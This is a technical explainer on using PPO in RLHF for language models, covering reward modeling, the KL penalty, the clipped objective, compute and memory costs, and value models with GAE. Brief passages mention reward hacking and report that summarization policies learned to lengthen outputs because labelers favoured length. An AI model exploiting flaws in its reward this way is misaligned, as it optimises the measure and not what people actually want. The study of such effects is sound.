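# PPO in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Sampling Cost, Training Stability and Reward-Model Error

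## How PPO trains a language model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any response, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for that last stage in the work that made RLHF well known, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still describes PPO as the principal algorithm for this stage. PPO samples responses from the language model, estimates how much better or worse each did than expected, and makes small changes to the probabilities of the tokens (the word fragments that make up the model's text).

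PPO training starts from a model that developers have pretrained on a large body of text and then, usually, fine-tuned on human-written examples of the task. This supervised model can already do the task to some extent, and PPO trains it further.

### One prompt and four models

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The post is the prompt. The model in training writes a summary of under 48 tokens, one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the *policy* because it is a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The summary from their largest trained policy opens with "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach." A complete response is called a *rollout*.

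Three more models then process the same text. The *reward model* gives a single score, and only to the finished summary. The *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, computes the probability it would have given to the same tokens, so that the policy's drift can be measured. The *value model*, or critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the reinforcement-learning stage strictly needs only a policy and a reward model. The reference model is used for the drift penalty, and PPO adds the value model.

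| Model | Output | During PPO | Starting weights in the summarization work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Probability of each next token | Trained | Supervised model |
| Reference model | The same probabilities, before any reinforcement learning | Frozen | Supervised model |
| Reward model | One score per complete response | Frozen | Supervised model, then fitted to comparisons |
| Value model | Expected reward from each partial response | Trained | Reward model |

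Stiennon and colleagues kept the value model's weights separate from the policy's, because updates to shared weights could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Their policy, reward model and value model were all the same size, but they don't have to be. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 6-billion-parameter value model for every policy, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. The reward model is frozen while PPO runs, but both teams describe going back to the labelers afterwards with samples from the new policy and training a new reward model. In the InstructGPT work, though, most of the comparisons came from the supervised models.

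### From comparisons to a reward

To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took the supervised model and added a new output layer that produces one number. No labeler ever supplies that number. Labelers see two summaries of a post and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s, turns such choices into scores by assuming that the chance of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

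P(a labeler prefers y₁ to y₀) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₀ are the two responses and r is the reward model's score. A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means 73% and a difference of 2 means 88%. Fitting the model means minimizing

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

where y_w is the response the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and E is the average over all comparisons. If the reward model already puts the winner two points ahead, that pair contributes a loss of 0.13. If it has the pair the wrong way round by two points, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient moves the two scores towards the right order. Only differences enter the loss, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. Both OpenAI teams therefore fixed the zero point by hand afterwards, by shifting the scores until human-written responses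 averaged 0.

Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per prompt by asking labelers to rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. Grouping all the pairs from one prompt into a single training example prevented the overfitting. It also took less compute, because the reward model had to process each response only once.

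The result is a *learned* reward, a guess from a limited number of comparisons at what these particular labelers would choose. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the Reddit work, calls the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences". A *verifiable* reward comes from a check, such as whether a final answer in mathematics is correct or whether a program passes its tests. It needs no comparisons or reward model, and any errors in it come from the check. PPO runs the same way on either kind, but the distinction matters when interpreting the evidence, because most recent experiments on PPO use verifiable rewards, and a method that works with a reliable check may behave differently with a learned score.

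PPO does not maximize the reward model's score alone. It maximizes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to response y, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same response, and β sets the price of drift. Averaged over responses that the policy itself samples, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the reward model learned to judge. Their 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended at a KL divergence of 14 with β = 0.05, so its average summary paid a penalty of 0.7 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale that is the gap between an even chance of winning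 a comparison and a chance of about two in three, which is not a trivial charge. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum with one term per token. In *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, NVIDIA's guide to its training library, each token receives its own share of the penalty, and the last token also receives the final reward.

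In the beach example, suppose the reward model gives the summary a score of 1.8 and the log ratio over the whole summary is 6 (the numbers are invented). With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, so R is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5.

### Policy gradient, value and advantage

The policy has to learn from that 1.5, and there is an obstacle. Sampling a token is a random draw, so no gradient flows back from the score through the text to the policy's weights. The *policy gradient* gets round this. Write s_t for the state at step t (the prompt and the tokens so far), a_t for the token sampled there, θ for the policy's weights and J(θ) for the expected reward. Then

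∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

The term ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) is the direction in which to move the weights to make token a_t more probable. For each sampled token, the update moves the weights in that token's direction, in proportion to R. The method is called *on-policy* because the formula averages over responses from the current policy, the version of the model being trained. If the responses came from another source, the formula would average over the wrong distribution.

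This estimate is right on average but very noisy. A response with a score of 1.5 pushes all its tokens up, even if this policy usually gets 2.0 on such a post. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s), any number that may depend on the state but not on the token sampled there. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone, because the part it removes averages to zero:

E[ b(s) ∇log π(a|s) ] = b(s) Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)

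= b(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s)

= b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The second line uses ∇log π = ∇π / π. The third uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

A toy example shows how a baseline affects noise in the gradient estimate. A policy has one adjustable weight and two possible tokens, A and B, each with probability one half. Raising the weight favours A, so ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The reward is 11 for A and 10 for B. With no baseline, sampling A gives a gradient of 5.5 and sampling B gives −5.0. The average, 0.25, correctly favours A, but each sample misses it by more than 5. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 changes the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5, so either sample gives a gradient of exactly 0.25. A poorly chosen baseline can increase the noise instead. For example, a baseline of −10 would give roughly double the spread seen with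 no baseline.

The usual choice is the *value* of the state, V(s), which is the reward to expect from that point on if the current policy finishes the response. The *advantage* is how much better a token or response did than that expectation. Suppose the value model predicts 1.0 from the post alone. The first token of the beach summary then has an advantage of 1.5 − 1.0 = +0.5. Suppose the prediction has risen to 1.9 halfway through, when the summary already includes the date and the bicycles. The remaining reward is the score of 1.8 minus, say, 0.1 of the penalty, so the next token has an advantage of 1.7 − 1.9 = −0.2 because the summary ended slightly worse than predicted. The main benefit of a value model is that it turns one score for the whole text into a separate signal for each token.

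Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, use the baseline argument to claim that value modeling is robust to imperfect models and resistant to reward hacking (the exploitation of flaws in a reward). This is true when the value model's prediction is only subtracted as a baseline, because a wrong prediction then adds noise without changing the goal. But PPO runs, including those of Stiennon and colleagues, commonly use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which replaces part of the observed outcome with the value model's later predictions. The derivation above does not cover that step, and an error in the value model can then bias the gradient.

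### The clipped objective

Sampling a batch of responses takes a lot of computation, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that doing this with the ordinary policy gradient often produces destructively large updates. Their replacement is the objective

L(θ) = E_t[ min( ρ_t(θ) Â_t , clip(ρ_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ) ]

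which training maximizes. Its symbols are:

- E_t is the average over the sampled tokens in the batch.
- Â_t is the estimated advantage of token t. It stays fixed during the update.
- ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t) is the token's probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. It starts at 1. (Schulman and colleagues write r_t, which is easy to confuse with a reward.)
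- clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is ρ_t itself inside that interval and the nearer end of the interval outside it.
- ε sets the width of the interval. Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2, and Ouyang and colleagues used the same figure.
- min takes the smaller of the two products, so the clipped objective is never higher than the unclipped one.

If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it and has a positive advantage, the objective stops increasing once its probability reaches 0.12. Before the policy has changed, ρ_t = 1 and the gradient of this objective is the policy gradient with advantages in place of raw rewards.

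The old policy, π_old, produced the current batch and changes with every batch, while the reference model, π_ref, stays the same for the whole run. Clipping limits how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability in a single round of updates. The KL term in the reward penalizes how far the policy has moved from π_ref since the start of the run.

A full training step, in the order of NVIDIA's guide, goes like this:

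1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model, or a checking program, scores them.
3. The value model predicts a value at every token.
4. The policy computes the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens.
5. GAE combines rewards and values into advantages.
6. The value model takes a gradient step that shrinks the squared error of its predictions.
7. The policy takes a gradient step on the clipped objective.

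The last two steps can repeat before the policy generates anything new. Stiennon and colleagues went over each batch four times. Ouyang and colleagues went over each batch once, splitting its 512 responses into eight minibatches of 64 and updating the policy after each. Their 256,000 responses therefore made 500 batches and 4,000 updates. From the second minibatch onwards, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the responses, so even this textbook version of PPO is only approximately on-policy.

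### From robots to chatbots

Schulman and colleagues first tested PPO on simulated robots and 49 Atari games. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simple simulated robots and Atari players, and by 2019 researchers were applying that idea to language models. The strongest early evidence that it worked for language came from OpenAI's 2020 research on summarization. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Some of the gain came from length, because labelers liked longer summaries and the policies learned to write them. OpenAI found that controlling for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's preference rate from 70% to 65%.

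In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from summarization to the range of prompts that customers submitted to OpenAI's API. Its best-known result is that labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That comparison slightly overstates PPO's contribution, because GPT-3 also lacked the supervised fine-tuning, which Ouyang and colleagues report brought a clear improvement of its own. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the InstructGPT models had become the default on the company's API, the first use of its alignment research in a product. Lambert recalls that ChatGPT, which followed, was widely understood to use a variant of PPO, and many early projects elsewhere copied the approach.

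Simpler methods soon followed. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons with a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model, so it needs neither sampling nor a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the sampling but drops the value model, and uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as its baseline. GRPO became the standard after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1 in 2025. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers then largely abandoned value models, citing their memory use, added complexity and unreliable estimates.

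In 2026 value models came back into use. In April, Shan and colleagues argued that the usual kind, which outputs a number in a single pass, is too limited for the task, and built one that reasons in text before giving an estimate. In July, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) described a method that uses a value model and one response per prompt, and reported its use in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. In August, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) presented a recipe that matched or beat a group baseline, also with one response per prompt. Wei and colleagues then compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, and found that PPO generally did better with small batches, while GRPO often caught up as batches grew. Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics,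 coding, terminal and control tasks with automatically computed rewards. Qi and colleagues also tried a task in which a written grading rubric determines the reward, which is closer to human judgement but is still not a reward model trained on people's comparisons.

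## Estimating the cost: memory, sampled tokens and GPU time

A PPO run generates its own training data and can use each batch only briefly, because on-policy samples go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose an early policy opens half of its summaries with "The author says", and training cuts that to one in fifty. The old batch contains hundreds of those openings but too few of their replacements to judge whether the new ones are any good. The probability ratio in the clipped objective can correct for small changes in the policy, but reweighting can't supply responses that the old policy hardly ever wrote.

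Each batch also has to be large, because a response carries little information. A response of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 targets in supervised fine-tuning, one for each token the model should have predicted, but only one score in PPO, and that score depends partly on chance in the sampling. Averaging over n independent responses divides the random error in the gradient by √n. With 1,024 responses the error is 1/32 of that from a single response, and halving it takes 4,096 responses.

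The number of sampled tokens and the GPU time for a run are therefore roughly those for one batch times the number of batches. The example below uses a batch of 1,024 responses, each 1,000 tokens long, from a policy with 7 billion parameters. The other three models are the same size.

### Memory

Training a model with Adam, the usual optimizer, takes about 16 bytes per parameter. The weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. The remaining 12 belong to the optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of its gradients. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for the weight. For PPO that gives

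policy and value model: 2 × 7 billion × 16 bytes = 224 GB

reward model and reference model: 2 × 7 billion × 2 bytes = 28 GB

and a total of 252 GB, which fills more than three GPUs with 80 GB each before any text has gone through them. The same arithmetic for the alternatives is in the table, along with the number of operations per response token, where N is the number of parameters.

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory | Operations per token |
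|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reward model, reference model | 252 GB | 20N |
| PPO with a group baseline and no value model | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 140 GB | 12N |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB | 8N |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Policy | None | 112 GB | 6N |

The value model accounts for 112 of PPO's 252 GB, but that share depends on the model sizes. By the same arithmetic, InstructGPT's four models, with a 175-billion-parameter policy, need about 3,260 GB, of which the much smaller value model takes 96 GB.

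Two other uses of memory grow with the length of the text. During generation, a model keeps a *key-value cache* of intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. For Llama 2 7B, a widely used open model of this size, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or half a gigabyte for a 1,000-token response. Holding the caches for all 1,024 responses at once would take more than 500 GB, twice as much as the four models. Many newer models need several times less because they share these results between parts of the network. During training, the model must also keep its *activations*, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses to compute gradients.

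*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) estimates, by extrapolating from smaller measurements, that full PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama needs about 220 GB with one response at a time, including 101 GB for activations. That leaves only 112 GB for the four models, or about 6 bytes for each trained parameter, so the estimate includes much less optimizer memory than the 16-byte rule does. A run with ordinary Adam on the GPUs should need the higher amount given by the 16-byte rule for the models, plus the memory for activations.

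### Operations

Passing one token through a model takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. A backward pass takes about twice as many, so training costs 6N per token. One PPO step on the example batch then costs, per response token:

- generation by the policy: 2N
- one pass each through the reward model, the reference model and the value model: 6N
- training the policy and the value model: 12N

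The total is 20N operations per token, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations for 7 billion parameters and 1.024 million tokens. Generation accounts for a tenth of them. Many libraries run the policy over the finished responses again to get exact log-probabilities, which adds 2N and makes generation's share smaller. Training on each batch four times, as OpenAI did for summarization, raises the training part to 48N and reduces generation's share to under 4%.

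### Why generation takes so much of the time

The shares of time are very different, because a GPU generates text one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the GPU has to read all the policy's weights from memory for every token. An NVIDIA A100 with 80 GB reads about 2 trillion bytes a second and can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It takes 7 milliseconds to read 14 GB of weights, but less than 0.05 milliseconds to perform the 14 billion operations for one token, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Scoring and training don't have this problem, because the response already exists and the GPU can process all its tokens together.

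Generating many responses at once is more efficient because the GPU produces a token for each response every time it reads the weights. The key-value cache limits how many responses can be generated together, since the GPU must hold it in memory and read it at every step. The following estimate assumes that a single A100 processes the whole example batch and has room for all four models. It also assumes that scoring and training run at half the GPU's peak speed, which means they take 14 minutes.

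| Responses generated together | Time per token step | Time to generate all 1,024 | Generation's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 ms | 2 hours | 90% |
| 10 | 8 ms | 14 minutes | 50% |
| 100 | 20 ms | 3½ minutes | 20% |

Generation would take a fifth of the time if a hundred responses of equal length were always in progress, so slow decoding alone doesn't make it the longest part of training. Real runs keep fewer responses in progress on average, partly because responses differ in length. If the batch is split over eight GPUs, generation takes 26 seconds in the best case and everything else takes about 100. If a single response reaches 10,000 tokens, its last 9,000 steps take more than a minute on one GPU while the other seven are idle. That response adds less than 1% to the number of tokens but raises generation's share of the time from a fifth to nearly half.

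Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OPPO*, found that GPU utilization during generation in PPO training stayed under 40% on three types of GPU, and that a few long responses delayed the whole step. The distribution of response lengths also shifted during training, which makes it hard to choose a good way to divide the GPUs in advance.

### Measured shares

Measurements with learned reward models roughly follow the estimate. Santacroce and colleagues ran one version of PPO on an A100, one response at a time, and the steps before the update took 17.2 of the 18.8 seconds per response. A version that used less memory could process four responses at a time, and those steps' share of the time fell from 92% to 75%. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports how long each stage of a training step took on 1,024 prompts, both in its own system and in a tuned version of Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat.

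| Setting | Share of time on generation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, DeepSpeed-Chat, 16 GPUs | 69% | Hu and colleagues |
| 7B, OpenRLHF, 16 GPUs | 56% | Hu and colleagues |
| 70B, DeepSpeed-Chat, 32 GPUs | 33% | Hu and colleagues |
| 70B, OpenRLHF, 32 GPUs | 50% | Hu and colleagues |

The share of PPO time spent on generation varies with the setup. In DeepSpeed-Chat, it dropped by half between 7 and 70 billion parameters because moving weights, scoring and training slowed down more than generation did. Earlier profiling by Hu and colleagues, also with a 7-billion-parameter model, found a share of 80%, a figure people often repeat without describing the setup.

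Higher figures come from tasks with long outputs, where the reward is usually verifiable. In a post for vLLM, a program for running language models fast, the OpenRLHF team says generation takes up to 90% of training time for models that write long chains of reasoning. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter coding agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Rollouts took 81.8% of the time, even with four times as many GPUs as training had. An agent's rollout is mostly text it reads, such as files and error messages, which a GPU can process in parallel. In one stretch that Zhu and colleagues timed with a larger model, the tokens the model wrote made up 3.3% of the total but took 73.5% of the time.

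Adding GPUs for generation reduces rollout time only modestly. Zhu and colleagues went from 16 rollout GPUs to 24 and cut rollout time by only 10.3%. Another eight removed a further 8.9% of the original time. Because the batch size stayed the same, each GPU had fewer responses to generate but just as many weights to read, which corresponds to moving from the bottom row towards the top in the estimate above. They calculate that even with unlimited GPUs, rollouts would take 216 seconds, compared with 164 for training. These numbers are for long coding sessions, but the reasoning applies to any batch of fixed size.

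### The price of a whole run, and of DPO

Timings like these allow a first estimate of GPU time. The 256,000 responses of the InstructGPT run would fill 250 of the example's batches. Hu and colleagues measured 471 seconds per batch for a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, so that many responses would take 33 hours, or about 520 GPU-hours. The same calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model gives about 10,000 GPU-hours, nearly twenty times as many for ten times the parameters. Both estimates assume responses as long as those in the benchmark and a single pass over each batch.

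The assumption most likely to fail is the one about response length. If a policy learns to write longer responses, as OpenAI's summarization policies did, each batch takes more compute than the last. A length penalty can limit this growth, but it also changes what the policy learns. Reflection AI penalized unnecessary tokens when it trained its model Beam. Its chief technology officer told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a model under a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task".

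DPO avoids the slow stage because it trains on existing text. It needs a forward and backward pass through the policy (6N) and a forward pass through the reference model (2N). Under the assumptions above, DPO would process the example's million tokens in about 6 minutes, while PPO would take 17 minutes when generating a hundred responses at a time and 28 when generating ten. Because DPO's data is fixed, a developer can also run the reference model once, store its log-probabilities and remove the model from memory, which reduces memory use to the 112 GB needed for supervised fine-tuning. PPO can't do this because it generates new text for every batch.

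A factor of three to five per token understates the gap between PPO and DPO in some ways, because PPO also needs a trained reward model before it can start and engineers to keep the generation and training software working together. The estimate also omits the compute used to sample DPO's pairs of responses, which narrows the gap even if another team did the sampling. For a team that already has a set of comparisons, DPO still takes much less compute and engineering work, so PPO is worthwhile only if it produces a sufficiently better model.

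### Reinforcement learning against pretraining

For years, developers could treat all of this as a small addition to the cost of pretraining. That is no longer true of the largest runs. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, compares the GPU-hours that three models took for each stage:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
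| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | above 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 |

The last row is the least reliable because Thinking Machines, the company behind Inkling, gave the duration of pretraining but not the number of GPUs, so Lambert estimated it. For Beam, Marshall reports the same reinforcement-learning figures as Lambert: 10,500 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs for four weeks and more than 100 million rollouts. Only Lambert reports the 6,144 GPUs for pretraining, but the figure is consistent with Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, who describes two months of training on several thousand GPUs.

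Lambert adds that GPU-hours don't measure how busy the GPUs are. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time on sampling, when the arithmetic units are mostly idle, so it accounts for a smaller share of the operations than of the GPU-hours, which are what a developer pays for. Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%.

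DeepSeek-R1 and Beam learned mostly from tasks that a program can check, so their compute use doesn't show that learning from human preferences now takes as much. Beam's training used 100 million rollouts that took up to four minutes of GPU time each, about 400 times as many rollouts as InstructGPT's. Checking at that scale also takes a lot of computing. Including experiments and evaluations, Reflection started about 1.3 billion isolated computing environments for the model to work in, on a fleet that peaked at 883,006 virtual processors. A run against a learned reward model needs only one more forward pass per response instead of such a fleet.

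### Savings that keep the same objective

The largest saving in GPU time has come from better software for generation. Inference engines such as vLLM keep more responses in progress at once by starting a new response as soon as another finishes and by dividing the cache into small blocks to reduce wasted memory. In the 7-billion-parameter test by Hu and colleagues, vLLM took 263 seconds on 4 GPUs, while DeepSpeed-Chat took 590 seconds on all 16, about nine times as much GPU time for the same stage. Hu and colleagues built OpenRLHF and tuned the competing system themselves. The engine holds its own copy of the policy, so the training program has to send it new weights after every update. That took 4 seconds per step at 7 billion parameters and 112 seconds at 70 billion, about 2.5% of the step. The engine and the training program can also compute slightly different probabilities for the same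 token, a mismatch that matters for stability.

It is harder to decide how to divide the GPUs among the stages. In that OpenRLHF test, generation had 4 GPUs, the policy and value model had 4 each, and the two frozen models had 2 each. If each group worked only during its own stage, the 16 GPUs were busy on average for a little over a third of the time that the job occupied them. The alternative is to use every GPU for each stage in turn. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) introduced a "hybrid engine" that switches the same GPUs between a training mode and a generation mode. Switching takes time because the two modes split the weights across GPUs differently. Hu and colleagues measured a switching time of 66 seconds per step at 7 billion parameters and 1,158 seconds at 70 billion, around a tenth of the total. *HybridFlow* (2024) reorganized the split to move less data, which cut the switching time by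 55% on average and by up to 89% for 70-billion-parameter models.

When models share a GPU, those that stay on it during generation take up memory that the cache could use, so fewer responses can be generated at once. Hu and colleagues blame this for much of the slowness of earlier systems. *Offloading* frees GPU memory by moving idle data to the computer's main memory. Moving the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter would free 168 of the example's 252 GB. NVIDIA's library puts the policy, the value model and vLLM on the same GPUs, and loads the value model only while it is predicting or training. Offloading adds delay because the data has to travel back and forth over a link far slower than the GPU's own memory.

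With low-rank adapters (LoRA), a developer freezes the original weights, adds a pair of small matrices beside each large one and trains only those, so gradients and optimizer data take up almost no memory. Santacroce and colleagues used LoRA to run PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model in 68 GB, which fits on one GPU. Four frozen copies of the model still took up 53 GB of that. The policy with its adapter switched off is the same as the reference model, and the value model with its adapter off is the same as the reward model it started from, so they used one model for each pair and saved about 20% of the memory. Their final version, Hydra-PPO, put all four roles on a single base model with separate adapters for policy and value. They used the freed memory for a larger batch, and the time per response fell from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds.

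Sharing one adapter between the policy and value model made training faster still, at 5 seconds per response, but the resulting models won only 46.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 on average. Hydra-PPO won 55.5% and the supervised model 48.6%. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hydra-PPO also did worse than plain LoRA, perhaps because a small model has less capacity to serve as both language model and reward model. Santacroce and colleagues considered full PPO too expensive to run, so it is unclear from their work how much adapters lose compared with full training. Hu and colleagues warn that LoRA can reduce performance.

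None of these methods reduces the memory used by activations, which becomes the main problem for long responses. A normal training pass keeps every token's activations until the backward pass reaches them. In *MetroRLHF*, Cui and Cheng avoid this by reusing the response's key-value cache, which already exists because the policy has just generated the response. Training can then process the response in blocks, starting from the last one. It runs each block forward and backward, passes the gradient on to the earlier blocks and then discards that block's activations. This gives the same gradient as a full pass.

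For a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 32,000 tokens of context, blocks of 1,000 tokens reduced peak memory from 72 to 12 GB but nearly doubled the training time, from 2.5 to 4.8 seconds. Blocks of 4,000 tokens look like a better compromise, at 20 GB and 2.8 seconds. An 8-billion-parameter model, which ran out of memory on a 192 GB GPU with ordinary training, needed 37 GB with the smallest blocks. But Cui and Cheng tested only on a single GPU, with LoRA adapters and without a value model. The cache is also valid only for the weights that produced it. PPO changes the weights several times per batch, so from the second update onwards it would have to recompute the cache or use a slightly inaccurate gradient.

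The reward model can start scoring a response while the policy is still generating it. In the system by Yan and colleagues, the reward model processes each response in pieces during generation, so only the last piece is left when the response ends. This doesn't change the scores or the update, but scoring then competes with generation for the GPU, so the system tests different piece sizes during the run and keeps the fastest. The system also starts a few extra prompts and carries unfinished responses over into the next step, which does affect the data. On questions from Stack Exchange, with a reward model trained on preference data, the two measures together reached the same reward in 2,300 minutes, compared with 4,300 for the PPO trainer in the open-source TRL library.

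## Training a value model and computing advantages

The accuracy of PPO's token-level advantages depends on the value model's predictions, which are often wrong on long responses. Since 2025, several teams have studied the causes and possible fixes. Nearly all of their tests use verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics, and only a few use a learned reward model.

### Generalized advantage estimation

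Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced, starts from one-step prediction errors. Before token t, the value model predicts V(s_t). One token later it predicts V(s_{t+1}). If r_t is the reward received at that token, the error is

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

After the last token no reward remains, so the next value is 0. (The general formula multiplies V(s_{t+1}) by a discount factor, which language-model training usually sets to 1.) A positive δ means that the response looks more promising with the token than without it. GAE adds up the errors from token t onwards and shrinks each later one by another factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1:

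A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + … = δ_t + λA_{t+1}

The second form is the practical one, because a program can work backwards from the last token. Take a response of four tokens with a final reward of 1 and predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8:

| Token | V(s_t) | δ_t | Advantage at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
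| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the observed reward minus the prediction for that token. At λ = 0 only δ_t is left. Values in between give a blend, as the first token at λ = 0.9 shows when the terms are regrouped:

A_1 = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.081 × 0.8 + 0.729 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.38

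The four weights add up to 1. The observed reward has a weight of 72.9%, and the value model's later predictions share the rest. Using these predictions in the estimate is called bootstrapping.

Lowering λ usually reduces variance, because the final reward depends on every random draw after the token, while the prediction one token later depends on a single draw. But it also lets errors in the value model bias the update. Suppose the prediction of 0.3 in the example should have been 0.7. At λ = 0, the second token then gets an advantage of −0.3 instead of +0.1, so the update makes a good token less likely. At λ = 1, the same error affects only the third token's baseline, where it adds noise but no bias.

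The choice of λ matters much more for long responses. The final error, which contains the reward, reaches a token n steps earlier with a weight of λⁿ. In a 48-token summary with the common setting of λ = 0.95, the first token still gets about 9% of that error. With λ = 0.99 and a distance of 2,000 tokens, the weight is only about 2 in a billion, so the advantage consists almost entirely of the value model's predictions.

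### Initialization and pretraining

Stiennon and colleagues initialized the value model from the reward model, and many later projects did the same. Both models turn text into a number, but a reward model has only learned to score finished responses. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, used this initialization to train a 32-billion-parameter policy on long mathematical reasoning. Responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell with them. The program that checked the answers did not reward brevity, so Yuan and colleagues blame the advantages. A reward model tends to give unfinished text a low score, and a lower one the earlier the text breaks off, so a value model copied from it predicts rising values along almost any response. Each δ is therefore a little too high regardless of the token, and these errors add up most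 in the advantages of the earliest tokens.

VC-PPO pretrains the value model before training the policy. The frozen policy generates responses, and the value model learns to predict their final rewards. The loss drops quickly at first, as the predictions reach the right range, and then slowly, as the value model learns which partial responses are promising. Stopping after the quick phase leads to a worse policy. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, the trained policy scored 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining and 30.1% with 100. With 150 steps it scored only 25.1%, perhaps because the value model had begun to overfit.

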